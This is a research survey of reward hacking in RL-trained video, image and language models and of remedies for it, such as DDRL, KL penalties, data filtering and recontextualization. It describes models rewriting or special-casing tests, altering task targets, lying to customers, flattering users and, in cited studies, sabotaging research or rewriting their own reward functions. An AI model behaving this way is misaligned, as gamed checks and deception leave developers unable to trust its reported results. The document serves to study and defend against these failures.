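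The evidence is a run with an unusually heavy penalty, $\beta = 0.1$, ten times the value in the main comparison. The KL divergence levelled off midway through training, yet unrealistic noise textures still appeared in later videos. This shows that a stable KL divergence does not guarantee good videos. It is weaker evidence for the proposed cause, because a policy can move towards artefacts while staying at a constant distance from the reference model.

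The proxy may also fail to penalise artefacts. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) used 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one with visible faults, such as distorted objects, for the same prompt. Eight existing reward models scored the clean image higher between 39% and 68% of the time, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50%.

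### How DDRL works

DDRL replaces the comparison with the reference model by an ordinary training loss on real videos. One round of training goes as follows:

1. Pick a prompt, which may include a starting image, and a real video that belongs to it.
2. Have the policy generate eight videos for that prompt, and score each with the reward model. Subtract the group's average score, then divide by $\beta$ times the group's standard deviation. The result is the video's advantage, $A$.
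3. At ten of the 20 denoising steps, add fresh noise $\epsilon$ to the real video and ask the policy to predict that noise.
4. Update the policy to minimise

$$\big\|\epsilon_\theta(\tilde x_t) - \epsilon\big\|^2 \;-\; A\,\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{t+1}),$$

where $\tilde x_t$ is the noisy real video and $x_t$ is one of the policy's own half-finished videos.

The first term pulls the policy towards real videos, and the second makes the steps that led to above-average videos more likely. Because the anchor depends only on real videos, the policy's strange half-finished videos no longer affect it. Training also doesn't require keeping a reference model in memory.

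The theorem concerns a slightly different objective. The first term in step 4 amounts to a forward KL penalty, and forward KL by itself has the wrong optimum. In the coding example, where the proxy pays 5 points for an exploit and 2 for an excellent solution, it gave the exploit 86% of the probability even with clean data. Ye and colleagues correct this by transforming the reward. For a single prompt, and with $\text{data}(y)$ as the share of outside examples that are $y$, they maximise

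$$\sum_y p(y)\,h\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}-\log Z\right) - \sum_y \text{data}(y)\log\frac{\text{data}(y)}{p(y)}, \qquad h(u) = -e^{-u},$$

where $Z = \sum_y \text{data}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. Setting the derivative equal to the same constant $\mu$ for every answer gives

$$h\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}-\log Z\right) + \frac{\text{data}(y)}{p(y)} = \mu.$$

With $\mu = 0$, the solution is

$$p^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\text{data}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

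which adds up to one, as it should. This is the theorem. The optimum is the data distribution tilted towards high reward, just as if developers could compute a reverse KL penalty against the data themselves.

The transform works because it caps every transformed reward below zero, and an answer missing from the data would need one above zero to receive any probability. In the coding example with clean data and $\beta = 0.5$, the transformed rewards are −2.92 for the ordinary solution, −0.40 for the excellent one and −0.001 for the exploit. The exploit is missing from the data, so it receives no probability, and the excellent solution receives 76%.

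However, Ye and colleagues left the transform out of the algorithm they tested to keep reward scales comparable across methods. Step 2 instead uses the group's scores directly, so the theorem does not apply to the trained models. Without the cap, a high enough reward can again outweigh the influence of the data, and any protection probably depends on what happens before training reaches its optimum.

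### Rewards and votes in the video experiments

The experiments used Cosmos2.5 models with 2 and 14 billion parameters and two reward models, VideoAlign and VBench. VideoAlign averages scores for visual quality, motion quality and agreement with the prompt. VBench averages five scores, including smoothness of motion and consistency of the subject. Ye and colleagues compared DDRL with two existing methods. FlowGRPO applies the KL penalty to the policy's own samples, while DanceGRPO has no KL penalty and starts each group of videos from the same noise.

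Fifteen people made about 9,600 comparisons between pairs of videos. Each cell in the table gives the proxy reward, then the net vote against DDRL. A net vote of −10.5, for example, means that DDRL's win rate was 10.5 percentage points higher than its loss rate.

| Model and method | VideoAlign, from text | VideoAlign, from image | VBench, from text | VBench, from image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, starting model | 0.408 (−22.9) | 0.079 (−4.2) | 0.830 (−8.9) | 0.810 (−15.7) |
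| 2B, DanceGRPO | 0.715 (−10.5) | 0.254 (−6.4) | 0.849 (−6.9) | 0.822 (−8.0) |
| 2B, FlowGRPO | 0.408 (−6.7) | 0.069 (−13.0) | 0.830 (−4.2) | 0.807 (−9.6) |
| 2B, DDRL | 0.604 | 0.177 | 0.842 | 0.819 |
| 14B, starting model | 0.359 (−8.4) | 0.058 (−12.5) | 0.820 (−4.5) | 0.813 (−4.5) |
| 14B, DanceGRPO | 0.494 (−4.9) | 0.160 (−5.9) | 0.834 (−3.1) | 0.818 (−4.2) |
| 14B, FlowGRPO | 0.476 (−6.7) | 0.128 (−11.6) | 0.829 (−7.3) | 0.808 (−5.4) |
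| 14B, DDRL | 0.555 | 0.134 | 0.835 | 0.819 |

Voters preferred DDRL in all 24 comparisons, although DanceGRPO earned a higher proxy reward in five of the eight settings. When the smaller model generated videos from text, DanceGRPO raised the visual quality score from −0.01 to 0.49 and the motion quality score from −0.45 to 0.16, but lowered the score for agreement with the prompt from 1.69 to 1.50. The average rose because the two gains outweighed the loss. DDRL raised all three scores, but by smaller amounts.

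The margins are often small. If the votes were spread evenly, each comparison had about 400, and if half of those were ties, the standard error is about 3.5 points. Under these assumptions, roughly half of the margins could individually be due to chance. It is more convincing that they agree in direction, though all 24 comparisons involve the same four DDRL models.

The table also gives less evidence of reward hacking in the rival methods than one might expect. In seven of the eight settings, DDRL beat the starting model by a wider margin than it beat DanceGRPO, which suggests that DanceGRPO also improved the videos, though less than DDRL did. FlowGRPO hardly changed the smaller model's reward, so it did poorly there because it failed to learn. The researchers trained these models for only 128 iterations to reduce hacking.

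The hacking is clearer after 256 iterations, when a separate vote compared each run with the starting model. The DanceGRPO run and two FlowGRPO runs each won at most 8% of comparisons and lost at least 32%, while DDRL won 32% and lost 16%. DanceGRPO's gain and later decline are consistent with overoptimization, and DDRL seems to have delayed or avoided the decline. But DDRL's proxy reward rose only from 0.604 to 0.627 in the second half of training, so there may have been little further optimization to cause a decline.

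### Who voted, and what else differed

About half of the fifteen voters co-wrote the paper, and the other half did not know the work. They saw the videos side by side, unlabelled and in random order, but someone who has spent months looking at DanceGRPO's over-coloured videos and FlowGRPO's blurry ones might still recognise them. Ye and colleagues pool the two groups' votes, so readers cannot check whether the outsiders agreed with the co-authors.

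The methods also differ in more than their anchor. For instance, FlowGRPO used ten denoising steps while the others used 20, and it steered generation towards the prompt in a way that DDRL did not. However, the researchers took some care over the comparison, using over 15% of their computing budget to tune the rival methods.

The real videos came from the high-quality dataset the team had already used for supervised fine-tuning, whose distribution matched that of the test prompts. They were therefore unlike the policy's outputs but very close to the target. The experiment supports adding good examples, such as the cookbook answer about eggs, but Ye and colleagues did not test unrelated ones. A developer also needs such a dataset, although DDRL used no more than 8,000 examples from it.

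When a finished model's diffusion loss on real videos had risen by more than 10%, its outputs were mostly hacked. Developers can use such a rise as a warning sign without collecting human votes, at least for methods that do not train on that loss. It would be less informative for DDRL, which directly trains the model to keep this loss low.

### A test with the model's own images

Developers without suitable real data can generate some before training. Ye and colleagues tried this with the image model Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, using a reward for rendering text correctly. The outside examples were images the model had generated before training.

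| Method | Text-rendering score (proxy) | Net vote against DDRL | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.566 | not compared | 1.13 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.846 | −53.0 | 0.80 |
| FlowGRPO | 0.845 | −22.1 | 1.03 |
| DDRL | 0.823 | 0 | 1.14 |

The rival methods tended to simplify the picture and put large text in the middle, which makes the words easy to read. DDRL kept more of the original style. Scores from ImageReward, a model of human preferences not used in training, match the votes, though in Hong and colleagues' test ImageReward scored the clean image higher only 68% of the time.

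This result is in one way more interesting than the video experiments, because the added images were poor at the rewarded skill. The starting model scored only 0.566, so the images could not have taught the policy to render text, but they could preserve realistic backgrounds and style, which the reward ignored. They were still answers to the same kind of prompt and close to the target in every respect except the lettering. The votes also don't show whether people preferred DDRL's images to the starting model's.

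Hong and colleagues instead used examples to improve the proxy. They tuned a vision-language model's instructions to detect artefacts, using about 200 images labelled as clean or faulty, then added the model's output to the reward. On one benchmark, with one standard reward, the realism score rose from 0.45 to 0.58 and the aesthetic score fell from 0.61 to 0.55. Unlike DDRL, which needs only good examples, this approach also needs examples of the fault.

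### Penalising changes in the finished images

Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, share part of the DDRL team's diagnosis. They object that the usual penalty compares denoising steps, while developers care about the finished images. Their method, DFR, keeps the usual penalty for stability and adds a second one, $R(p)$, on the distribution of finished images. The policy then minimises

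$$-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[r(x)] + \lambda R(p) + \beta\,\text{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}).$$

A penalty on a whole distribution is awkward to train on, because no single image has a distribution. The solution is to ask how much $R$ would change if the policy made a particular image slightly more often. That rate of change, $\delta R/\delta p$, gives each image its own adjusted reward:

$$r_{\text{eff}}(x) = r(x) - \lambda\,\frac{\delta R}{\delta p}(x).$$

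In one version, an image gets a higher reward for resembling the starting model's images and a lower reward for resembling the policy's other images. This version uses the outside examples to compute the reward, and the policy still trains only on images it generates.

On the same image model that DDRL used, DFR matched the peak reward of methods with a tuned KL penalty, increased diversity by up to 29%, and drifted no further from the starting model. In the text-rendering task, one version scored 0.96 with 17% more diversity and 1% more training time than its KL-tuned baseline. These gains matter because image models often lose diversity when they reward hack. But diversity doesn't measure the true reward, and a policy could exploit a faulty proxy in many different styles.

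### The closest tests in language models

KL penalties on the policy's own answers remain the most popular choice in language models, as Lambert notes in his textbook. A direct test of the alternative, a supervised loss on outside answers, would train a language model by reinforcement learning with and without that loss, then count the reward hacks. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a test. Several experiments come close, but each lacks some part of this design.

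In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) briefly trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on clean data, identified the main directions in which its weights moved, and then restricted weight changes during reinforcement learning to those directions. The task was maths with a loophole in the prompt. After two passes over the data, the true reward was 0.00 with ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.51 to 0.53 with the restriction.

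Most of this large difference came from avoiding a collapse. True reward peaked at 0.505 in the ordinary run and at no more than 0.541 in the restricted runs, so stopping the ordinary run early would have secured most of the benefit. The restriction also removes part of every update, which may slow all learning, including learning to hack. A comparison run limited to the same number of random directions would show whether the clean examples mattered, but this preliminary study did not include one.

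*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) found that changing the supervised data before reinforcement learning did not prevent reward hacking when reinforcement learning itself was unrestricted. It tested two models fine-tuned on different data mixtures. During reinforcement learning, the share of the first model's answers that passed the tests rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The second model's share of correct answers fell from 31.2% to 0.5%. Both models already hacked more than half the time before reinforcement learning, so this was a hard test of the approach.

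Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, mixed in outside answers and measured hacking, but used only supervised training. They taught two small models to hack coding tasks under the instruction "You are a helpful assistant", and added answers that the starting model had written without any instruction. The added answers lowered the hacking rate under other instructions from 70% to 9% for one model and from 87% to 25% for the other. The rate fell even under instructions that appeared in neither dataset. Under the original instruction, both models still hacked more than 85% of the time.

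In a second experiment, Zhao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model on programming problems where it could exploit the grader by writing its own test function. They penalized the policy for differing from the starting model on answers it wrote without the training instruction, and compared this with an ordinary KL penalty of the same weight. They added no outside answers in this experiment.

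| Training | Hacking rate under the training instruction | Average accuracy under four instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.0% | 39.5% |
| No penalty | 49.8% | 44.0% |
| Ordinary KL penalty | 0.0% | 40.3% |
| KL penalty without the training instruction | 0.2% | 44.2% |

The accuracy figures vary by several points between runs, and a lighter ordinary penalty might have kept more of the gain. But both penalties used the policy's own answers, and both almost eliminated hacking, so the failure that Ye and colleagues found in video models does not necessarily occur in text models. A starting model that never writes its own test function may give that exploit a very low probability, which would make the penalty large for answers that use it.

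## Tests in coding tasks with known loopholes

Researchers who plant a loophole in a coding task can count how many answers exploit it, then add or remove training data and see whether the count changes. Some of these experiments measure the hacking itself. Others measure emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts behaving badly in unrelated situations. Learning to hack can cause emergent misalignment, but a remedy may reduce one without changing the other.

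### How the loopholes work

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) bases its tasks on an arithmetic game. The model receives a few numbers and a target, and must reach the target using each number once. With 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 22, for example, 3 × 5 + 7 is a solution. The model writes its solution in one file and a program in another file tests it, but the model can change both files. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes, and the true reward is 1 if the expression solves the original problem. An answer with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0 is a hack. The model could rewrite the test so that it always passes, or change the target to 15 and answer 3 + 5 + 7.

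The benchmark ImpossibleBench instead uses tests that contradict the task. No correct solution can pass them, so every pass is a hack.

Models don't always learn to use the loopholes in their training tasks. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless their prompts told them to look for exploits. The researchers then fine-tuned several models on 371 examples covering 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When the prompt asked for exploits, GPT-OSS 20B, an open OpenAI model, and Qwen 3 32B both succeeded about 35% of the time. When it didn't, GPT-OSS still hacked in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%. A low hacking rate after a remedy is therefore evidence that the remedy worked only if the same model hacks without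 it.

### Mixing in questions about a constitution

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested whether training on good conduct would prevent reward hacking. They taught GPT-OSS 20B a constitution of five rules, including never to game an evaluation. Then they trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks that all had loopholes, for 50 steps, each with 40 tasks and eight attempts per task.

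Without the constitution, this training raised the hacking rate on Impossible-LiveCodeBench, the programming-puzzle part of ImpossibleBench, from 3% to 38%. Models that had learned the constitution also learned to hack, with the rate reaching 52% when the constitution only assigned the model the rules and 13% when it gave a reason for them.

In another version, the researchers kept rewarding the policy for following the constitution during the coding training. They added 125 single-turn questions to each step and used a judge to score eight answers per question. These answers outnumbered the coding attempts by about three to one but made up only about a quarter of the text, because a coding attempt could include up to 32 tool calls. The policy wrote all the answers, so the mismatch was between the added questions and the coding tasks. As a control, they added ordinary chat requests instead.

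On ImpossibleBench, the models hacked at least as much with constitution questions mixed into their training as with chat requests or nothing mixed in. The constitution questions did reduce hacking on School of Reward Hacks, a set of mostly non-coding, single-turn tasks whose prompts reveal an exploitable grading rule. One task, for example, is to write a thank-you note that will be graded by counting words like "grateful". The two models hacked 26% and 24% of the time with constitution questions mixed in, compared with 37% for both with chat requests. The added training therefore reduced hacking only on tasks that resembled it, as expected if the objection about conditional behaviour is correct.

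In the coding tasks, the difference between 52% and 13% was within the variation between repeated runs, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate reduction. Khursheed and colleagues also note that constitution training might work better if it used multi-turn tasks or made up more of the data.

Using coding tasks without deliberate loopholes made a much larger difference. When the researchers trained the same two models on bug-fixing tasks and restored the original tests before grading, the hacking rates on Impossible-LiveCodeBench were 0.5% and 6.4%. They did not mix sound and hackable coding tasks. Varying the share of hackable tasks would be a useful experiment, because developers often know that some of their tasks are faulty but not which ones.

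### Easier problems and the order of training

Another way to change the mix of prompts is to add easier problems, even if they have the same loophole. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming problems in which it could replace the function that runs the tests. They compared three datasets of equal size. Before training, the model solved 20% of the problems in the hardest set, 38% in the middle one and 49% in the easiest.

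All ten runs on the hardest set ended in hacking, compared with six of ten on the easiest. Hacking also began about 70 steps later on the easiest set. Extending the runs on that set from 400 to 800 steps produced only minor changes, so the easier problems seem to have reduced hacking as well as delayed it.

Wong and colleagues suggest that correct answers compete with hacks. How strongly training reinforces an answer depends on how far its reward exceeds the average for the same problem. Suppose a hack and a correct answer both receive the full reward. If a fifth of the other answers are correct, the hack beats their average by 80% of the full reward. If half are correct, it beats the average by only 50%, and the correct answers are reinforced just as strongly as the hack. Filters that discard easy problems to save computing time, like the one Amazon's team used, could therefore make hacking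 more likely in tasks with loopholes.

The order of the problems also matters. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained Qwen models on a similar set of problems and recorded when hacks first made up half of all answers. Hacks reached that level sooner when the easy problems came first than under many other orders. This result may have the same explanation as the benefit of easier problems, although the two seem to conflict. An easy-first order leaves the hard problems together at the end, when there are few correct answers to compete with a hack.

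To find better problem orders, the researchers built a simulator that estimates how reinforcing a hack or a correct answer on one problem changes the model's behaviour on the others. They fitted it to a small number of completed runs, then used it to choose four orders from a larger set. In real training, hacking became dominant 96.6% later on average with these orders than with four standard ones, and accuracy before that point was slightly higher. The method required no new problems and no fix to the loophole, but it only delayed hacking, so a developer would still need to notice the hacking and stop training.

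### Hacked examples in the supervised data

In the experiments above, the policy found the loophole during reinforcement learning, but a policy can also learn a hack earlier, from outside examples. Developers often fine-tune a model on a stronger model's solutions before reinforcement learning starts, and they usually keep every solution that passes the tests.

Khalifa and colleagues followed this procedure with solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, which occasionally cheated when it could not solve a problem. These hacks passed the tests along with the honest solutions. Fewer than 200 of the 15,599 examples that passed, about 1.2%, were hacks.

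Without these examples, only two of eight models learned to hack during reinforcement learning. After fine-tuning on the examples, the models still almost never hacked at first, but several began to do so within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. The hacking rate peaked at 80% to 90% during training in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, but stayed below 20% in Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B and near zero in Llama 3.1 8B.

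Even a few examples can matter because they may lead the policy to produce the hack occasionally, which reinforcement learning can then amplify. The examples also influenced which hack the model used. Qwen2.5-7B, which had seen them, nearly always disabled the test, while Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to hack without them, changed the target number.

In the most informative comparison, the researchers removed the hacked examples before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B and changed nothing else. Hacking then stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the true reward reached about 0.78, the highest of any remedy they tried. Since fine-tuning on only the honest examples didn't lead to hacking, this shows that the hacked examples were the cause.

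Another experiment varied the share of hacks in smaller datasets of 2,000 examples. With 5% hacks, or 100 examples, Llama 3.2 3B eventually hacked about 80% of the time. The larger dataset contained more hacks but had left the same model below 20%. The share of hacks seems to matter as well as the number, so adding honest examples may help when developers cannot find every hack. However, the larger dataset also gave the model more practice at honest solutions, and *Homeopathic Learning* found that clean examples can sometimes strengthen the effect of poisoned ones.

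These results support filtering, but Khalifa and colleagues could identify every hack because arithmetic is easy to check. Most developers have only the tests that the hacks already passed. Filtering also leaves the loophole open, so the two models that hacked without seeing any examples would presumably still find it.

### How much a filter based on tests lets through

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, examined real data that had passed this kind of filter. One dataset contained records of an AI agent fixing software bugs. Its creators kept the records whose final code passed the tests and used them to fine-tune an open coding model. Rajan selected 873 fixes whose code differed from the reference solutions and ran them alongside those solutions.

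In 19.4% of cases, the two programs gave different results on an input described in the bug report. Many of the differences were harmless, such as changes in formatting. A language model reviewing the evidence judged 6.9% of the fixes to be wrong, and a similar audit of a second dataset gave 5.4%. No person checked these judgements. A second model judged more of the first dataset's fixes to be wrong, and counting every fix that either model rejected would raise that dataset's figure to 10.5%.

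A wrong fix can be a hack or an ordinary mistake. One fix treated the exact input used in the test as a special case, which is clearly a hack. Another loaded only 400 of the 589 components it should have, which could be a mistake. The 6.9% therefore cannot be compared directly with the 1.2% in *Countdown-Code*, and Rajan did not train models to measure the effect on later hacking. But the audit shows that passing the tests is weak evidence that an example is clean.

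Better filters seem affordable. For 55 of the 60 fixes judged wrong in the first dataset, Rajan's system wrote a new test that the reference solution passed and the fix failed. The programs that compared the fixes with the reference solutions cost about $46 in model fees, but they require reference solutions for every task, and many datasets lack them.

### Removing hacks during reinforcement learning

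Developers can also look for hacks among the policy's own answers and drop any they find before each update. Wong and colleagues tried this with two imperfect detectors. One used the model's internal activations, but in some runs the model still learned kinds of hacks that the detector had missed from the start. The other was a language model judge, and dropping the answers it flagged brought no benefit.

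Even with a perfect detector, training might still reinforce overwriting the test function, because an answer can do this and also solve the problem. Such an answer has a true reward of 1, so a filter that removes only hacks would keep it.

A penalty discourages the policy from repeating a hack, whereas dropping the hack from training only takes away its reward. In *Countdown-Code*, reducing the reward for hacks kept the hacking rate below 20% in a model that had already learned from hacked examples, while the model's true reward continued to improve. Hacks were easy to detect there because each one required changing a file that should have stayed the same. A developer who can detect that change could also block it and close the loophole.

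Developers can also turn the hacks they find into training data. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes how one model's developers used hacking cases to create examples for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. They also removed leaked solutions from the coding environments and had a dedicated agent search for weaknesses until it found no more. Because they used all these measures together, it is hard to tell how much of any improvement came from the examples.

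### Keeping misbehaviour from spreading

Before most of these experiments, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on a series of tasks that began with flattery and progressed to more serious forms of gaming (*Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, 2024). A small proportion of the time, the trained models then rewrote their own reward function, which they had never been trained to do. Adding ordinary harmlessness training did not prevent this.

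*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) found a similar gap in coding tasks that Anthropic had used to train its models. A model that learned to hack these tasks also became willing to sabotage research and cooperate with malicious users. Safety training on chat-style prompts made it behave well in chat, but the misalignment persisted when it worked as an agent, and more varied safety training helped. This fits the result with constitution questions, where the benefit was also limited to tasks like those in the added data. Neither result suggests that safety data works better when it differs from the tasks where the problem occurs.

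In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) compared adding general data to the training set against using a KL penalty. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on four datasets of subtly harmful answers, covering insecure code and bad legal, medical and security advice. The training was supervised, so there was no proxy reward to hack. The general data consisted of harmless requests with good answers, in an amount equal to 5% of the fine-tuning data. These examples were unlike the harmful ones, and in most versions another model had written them.

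The researchers also tried choosing the added examples instead of picking them at random. They scored each one by

$$s = \frac{L_{\text{mis}} - L_{\text{aligned}}}{L_{\text{aligned}} + \varepsilon},$$

where $L$ is the average of $-\log$ probability that a model assigns to each piece of the answer, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that keeps the score stable. A high score means that misaligned models find the answer much less likely than the original model does. The misaligned models came from other datasets, so the method did not depend on having seen the harmful data in advance. The researchers also removed refusals, which scored highly but made the trained model less coherent.

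The table shows results averaged over the four datasets. The first two columns of results come from general questions, and the last comes from questions like those in the harmful data.

| Defence | Misaligned answers, general | Incoherent answers, general | Misaligned answers, same subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% |
| Random general examples | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% |
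| General prompts answered by the original model | 1.9% | 14.5% | 36.6% |
| Selected general examples | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% |

The added examples almost eliminated the wider misalignment but did not reduce the harmful behaviour the model was directly trained on. The researchers count this as a strength, because they wanted a defence that would still let customers teach a model new tasks. For reward hacking it would be a weakness, because if the result carries over, interleaved data might keep a hacking model from becoming malicious elsewhere while it continues to hack. The ordinary answers that Zhao and colleagues added had much the same limit, since their models kept hacking under the original instruction.

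The KL penalty reduced both kinds of misbehaviour and kept answers coherent, but it could block useful learning. In one test, the model had to learn arithmetic in which the symbols had swapped meanings. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy, and adding random general examples made little difference. With the penalty, the model scored 1% or less. The penalty did not hurt performance on a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese. When the researchers trained a smaller model on maths by reinforcement learning, accuracy was 90.7% without a defence, 87.7% with a KL penalty and 91.3% with 5% general examples. Most of the other figures come from single runs, so small differences between them are unreliable.

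The content of the added data may matter as much as the quantity. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compared harmless instruction data with self-reports, in which the model describes itself, with each at 1% to 33% of the training mix. The self-reports generally protected better against emergent misalignment. At 33%, either kind of data increases the number of training examples by half.

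### Documents that call hacking acceptable

Added data can also make matters worse. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tried to weaken the link between hacking and wider misalignment before reinforcement learning began. They created roughly 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a legitimate way to help developers find and fix faults. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on an equal mix of these documents and ordinary text, then on coding problems with incorrect tests. The documents did not resemble the coding tasks or the answers the model would write for those tasks.

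The model passed the usual checks for having absorbed the documents' message, as it described hacking favourably, defended this view in debate and approved of its own hacked answers. It then learned to hack sooner than a model that had not seen the documents. Both eventually hacked almost 100% of the time, but the model trained on the documents became more misaligned. Its four runs scored from 0.37 to 0.55 on a combined misalignment score from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for five runs without the documents.

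The documents had raised the score before reinforcement learning, mainly because of one test about disrupting a monitoring system. Leaving out that test did not change the conclusion. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened the model's existing association between hacking and misconduct instead of replacing it.

A separate experiment tried to create a new association by training a model on documents that described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. After learning to hack, this model gave more consequentialist answers to ethical questions, while learning to hack without the documents had little effect on such answers. Documents can therefore influence what a model learns later, but a developer can't assume that a model which endorses the documents' message will generalise in the intended way. These results come from one model on one set of tasks,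 and a larger or more specific collection of documents might work better. In the same setting, putting a similar message in the prompt during reinforcement learning did prevent the wider misalignment, although the model still learned to hack.

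## Experiments that change the prompt between answering and training

In Jose and Stastny's experiment, a message in the training prompt prevented wider misalignment where documents with a similar message had failed. Recontextualization uses prompts to counter hacking itself. The model answers under one instruction, then trains on that answer paired with a different instruction. As with wrong-prompt pairs for reward models, the answer doesn't match its prompt, but here the question stays the same and the policy itself trains on the pair.

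### How recontextualization works

Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues (2025), in *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, introduced this method. Suppose a policy writes emails to customers about late orders, and the reward model sometimes prefers a comforting lie. One round of training goes as follows:

1. Add "be honest" to the request and have the policy write several emails.
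2. Score the emails with the usual faulty reward.
3. Replace "be honest" with "lie to the user", and compute the update as if the policy had written the emails under that instruction.

In ordinary training, rewarding a lie makes the policy more likely to lie in response to ordinary requests. Recontextualization generates emails with a prompt that says "be honest", which leaves fewer lies to reward, then trains on them with a prompt that asks for a lie. Rewarding the remaining lies makes the policy more likely to lie when asked to, while training on the truthful emails teaches it to tell the truth even when the prompt asks for a lie.

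A simplified calculation shows why the direction of the change matters when developers select high-scoring answers and fine-tune on them. Let $q$ be the share of lies among the selected answers, and $p$ the policy's probability of lying under the training prompt. Each lie pushes the log-odds of lying, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, up in proportion to $1-p$, and each truthful answer pushes them down in proportion to $p$. The average push is

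$$q(1-p) - (1-q)p = q - p.$$

Training makes lying more common if the selected answers contain more lies than the policy would produce under the training prompt. If the tendency to lie is partly shared across prompts, the increase carries over to ordinary requests.

For example, suppose a policy lies 5% of the time under "be honest", 20% under a neutral prompt and 90% under "lie to the user", and selecting by reward doubles the odds of a lie.

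| Answers written under | Trained under | Lies in the data ($q$) | Lies expected ($p$) | Push towards lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Neutral | 33% | 20% | +13 |
| Be honest | Be honest | 10% | 5% | +5 |
| Be honest | Neutral | 10% | 20% | −10 |
| Be honest | Lie | 10% | 90% | −80 |
| Lie | Neutral | 95% | 20% | +75 |

A researcher on a related project gives much the same explanation in the discussion of *Inoculation prompting* (2025), saying that the training prompt helps by making the model's behavior worse than the behavior in the data.

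### Gameable criteria, faulty tests and flattery

Azarbal and colleagues first used School of Reward Hacks, whose prompts reveal an exploitable grading rule. GPT-4.1-mini wrote 50 answers to each task, a judge scored them by that rule, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the highest-scoring answers. A separate judge then rated hacking from 0 to 10. When the researchers instructed the model not to exploit the rule while answering, then replaced that instruction with one to exploit it for training, the hacking score fell 0.34 points below the starting model's, and answer quality stayed at about 9.2 out of 10. Using the same prompt for both steps increased hacking, whether the prompt encouraged it, discouraged it or was neutral.

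The meaning of the training prompt also mattered. When answers were written under a neutral prompt, training on them with an irrelevant instruction or one that discouraged the exploit did not help. A general instruction to overfit to the evaluation criteria worked better than one describing the specific exploit, which suggests that developers may not have to predict every exploit.

In the second experiment, the same model solved short Python problems with three visible tests, the first of which was always wrong. The reward was the number of tests passed, so the highest-scoring answers often treated the faulty test as a special case. Ordinary training raised the share of hacks to as much as 33%. When the model answered with a prompt to write general solutions, but was trained on those answers with a prompt to do anything to pass the tests, about 11% of its answers were hacks and more than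 53% were correct.

Recontextualization also improved behaviour here when the researchers trained on one answer per problem, without using reward to select it. Part of the benefit therefore comes from context distillation, which means teaching the policy to behave the same way without the honest instruction as with it.

Another experiment rewarded Qwen3-8B-Base for both quality and flattery over three rounds of selection and fine-tuning. The true reward reached about 16.5 with recontextualization and 15.5 with ordinary training. On prompts likely to invite flattery, the recontextualized models flattered users less without losing quality.

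### Deception under reinforcement learning

The deception experiment is closer to the usual setting for reward hacking, because the policy kept generating new answers as it trained. The researchers labeled training data for a reward model using a lie detector that caught 70% of lies. An undetected lie was worth 2 points, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B against the reward model for about 300 steps with GRPO, an algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the average for its prompt.

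Ordinary training raised the deception rate by up to 48.6 percentage points. Having the model answer under a "be honest" prompt and then training it under a neutral prompt lowered the rate by 1.7 points. This combination reached a higher true reward than ordinary training, as did answering under either the honest or the neutral prompt and training under "lie to the user". Using "lie to the user" in both steps did not work as well.

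Azarbal and colleagues later found a confound. GRPO excludes some answers from the update when their probability has already shifted too far. Changing the prompt shifted many probabilities, so many answers were excluded, which limited how much the policy learned. The researchers got comparable results when they reproduced this effect in ordinary training or changed the prompts to random instructions. They now recommend a different calculation that avoids the problem. They still think the prompt's meaning is important, but the large reduction in deception is weak evidence for that view.

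The earlier calculation also gives a different answer for this kind of reinforcement learning. If a lie earns $\Delta$ more than a truthful answer, their rewards relative to the average are $(1-q)\Delta$ and $-q\Delta$. The push towards lying, leaving aside GRPO's limits on updates, is then

$$q(1-p)(1-q)\Delta + (1-q)p\,q\Delta = q(1-q)\Delta.$$

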